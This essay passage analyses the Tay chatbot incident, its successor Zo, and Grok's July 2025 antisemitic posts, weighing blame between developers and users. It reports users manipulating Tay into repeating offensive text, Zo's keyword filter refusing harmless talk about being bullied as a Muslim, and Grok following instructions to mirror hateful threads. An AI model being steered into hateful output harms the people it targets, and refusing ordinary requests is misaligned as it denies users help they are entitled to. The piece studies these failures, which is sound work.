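In *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, an article published by the Future of Life Institute, Scherer (2016) asked whether the law should blame the designers of a learning system or the people who corrupt it. He saw some reasons to be lenient with designers. Rules of politeness vary between situations and cultures, so programming them all in advance is very hard, and restrictions that stop a system from learning bad things may also stop it from learning good ones. A warning label also would not have deterred Tay's trolls.

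But Scherer also saw problems with putting most of the blame on users. It may be impossible to trace where a system learned something. If it learned from thousands of small remarks, holding any one speaker liable seems unfair, and some people may teach it bad things without meaning to. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to guard against corruption. His point about tracing applies much better to the reply about Ricky Gervais, whose source nobody has found, than to the dictated tweets, where the thread shows who supplied the words. Those users deserve blame for what they dictated, but Microsoft is no less responsible for making it possible.

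### The case for testing in public

Lee also defended the idea of a public launch. He wrote that Microsoft could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes", so developers need to work with many people, "often in public forums".

Miller and colleagues also held that nobody can predict what learning software will do, but they drew the opposite conclusion, that developers should first test it on volunteers in a controlled setting. They thought a university review board, which vets research on people, would probably have objected to Tay. They called for similar boards for all learning software that deals with the public. They also wanted developers to be open about what they don't know, control what the software learns from at first, and test and filter it more than other software.

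They suggested Candid as a safer model. It was a social network whose software learned from users' posts but only scored them and held back the hostile ones. This avoids the risk of offensive output, but it would not have given Microsoft a conversational bot. Testing with volunteers is also imperfect, since people who sign up for a study may not behave like a crowd from 4chan.

Still, Lee's argument supports only some contact with the public, and doesn't show that Microsoft had to let everyone on Twitter use Tay on the first day, with the results visible to all. People such as Zoë Quinn, whom Tay insulted, had not agreed to take part in a test. Nadella told Quartz that Tay was "a research project, not a product effort", and seemed to mean this as a partial excuse. But if Tay was research, the case for the safeguards that protect research subjects is stronger. He also said Microsoft was now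 asking whether to launch a bot on a different body of text first and watch it, which is close to what its critics had recommended.

### Tay's return and its successor

Lee had promised Tay would stay offline until Microsoft was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent". Five days later, on 30 March, Tay was tweeting again. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reported that it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, to itself and several other accounts. The message looks like a stock reply to people who wrote too quickly. If Tay treated its own tweets as new messages, each reply would have set off another. Tay also posted about smoking drugs in front of the police.

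NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* quotes Microsoft as saying that staff had "inadvertently activated" the bot during testing. Microsoft did not deliberately break Lee's promise, but it was careless to test Tay in a way that could reach an account with more than 200,000 followers. The loop did not require an attacker, and a rule that Tay must ignore its own tweets would probably have prevented it.

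In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor, Zo, built on the same technology as XiaoIce. It launched on the messaging service Kik instead of Twitter, so most of its replies did not reach a large audience. Microsoft promised "strong checks and balances" against exploitation and programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion. In July 2017, without a coordinated attack, Zo nevertheless told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent" in an exchange about health care. Microsoft said it had acted to eliminate such behaviour.

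Zo's filters also blocked harmless messages. In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, Zo replied sympathetically when the writer said "I get bullied sometimes", but refused to talk about religion when the writer added "for being Muslim". The filter apparently reacted to words in the user's message, which would also explain how Zo could bring up the Quran when the user had asked about something else. Microsoft retired Zo in stages during 2019.

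### What Microsoft's leaders said they had learned

On the day of Tay's accidental return, Nadella told a Microsoft event that bots should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful. "Tay was not up to these marks", he said, according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he went further than Lee had. He said that Microsoft must "foresee these attacks" and that making AI behave properly "is our accountability", Shepherd reports in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*.

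Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in February 2023 that Tay was "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on AI safety and ethics. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) gave Tay part of the credit for Microsoft's lead over Google at the time. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* gives some support to Scott's claim, reporting that Microsoft had few internal processes for governing AI before Tay. The link between Tay and Microsoft's commercial success is much weaker, since Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, three years after Tay. Scott was also speaking in the week that Microsoft launched a new Bing using OpenAI's technology, when he had good reason to present the company as careful.

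### Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI had a similar embarrassment on 8 July 2025, when Grok, its chatbot on X (formerly Twitter), praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and gave a far more specific explanation than Microsoft had. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update had added outdated instructions to the text that guides Grok's replies, and they were live for 16 hours. Engineers found the harmful lines by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. These lines included an instruction not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and another to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, so in a thread that contained hate speech it tended to produce more.

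On this account, xAI's own instructions caused the problem by making Grok imitate whatever text it was given, and xAI could fix it by deleting them. The cause was not a repeat command or learning from users. Musk still put some of the blame on users, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and open to manipulation.

The instructions may not have been purely an accident. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". One of the outdated lines that xAI blamed therefore meant much the same as a line it had just added on purpose.
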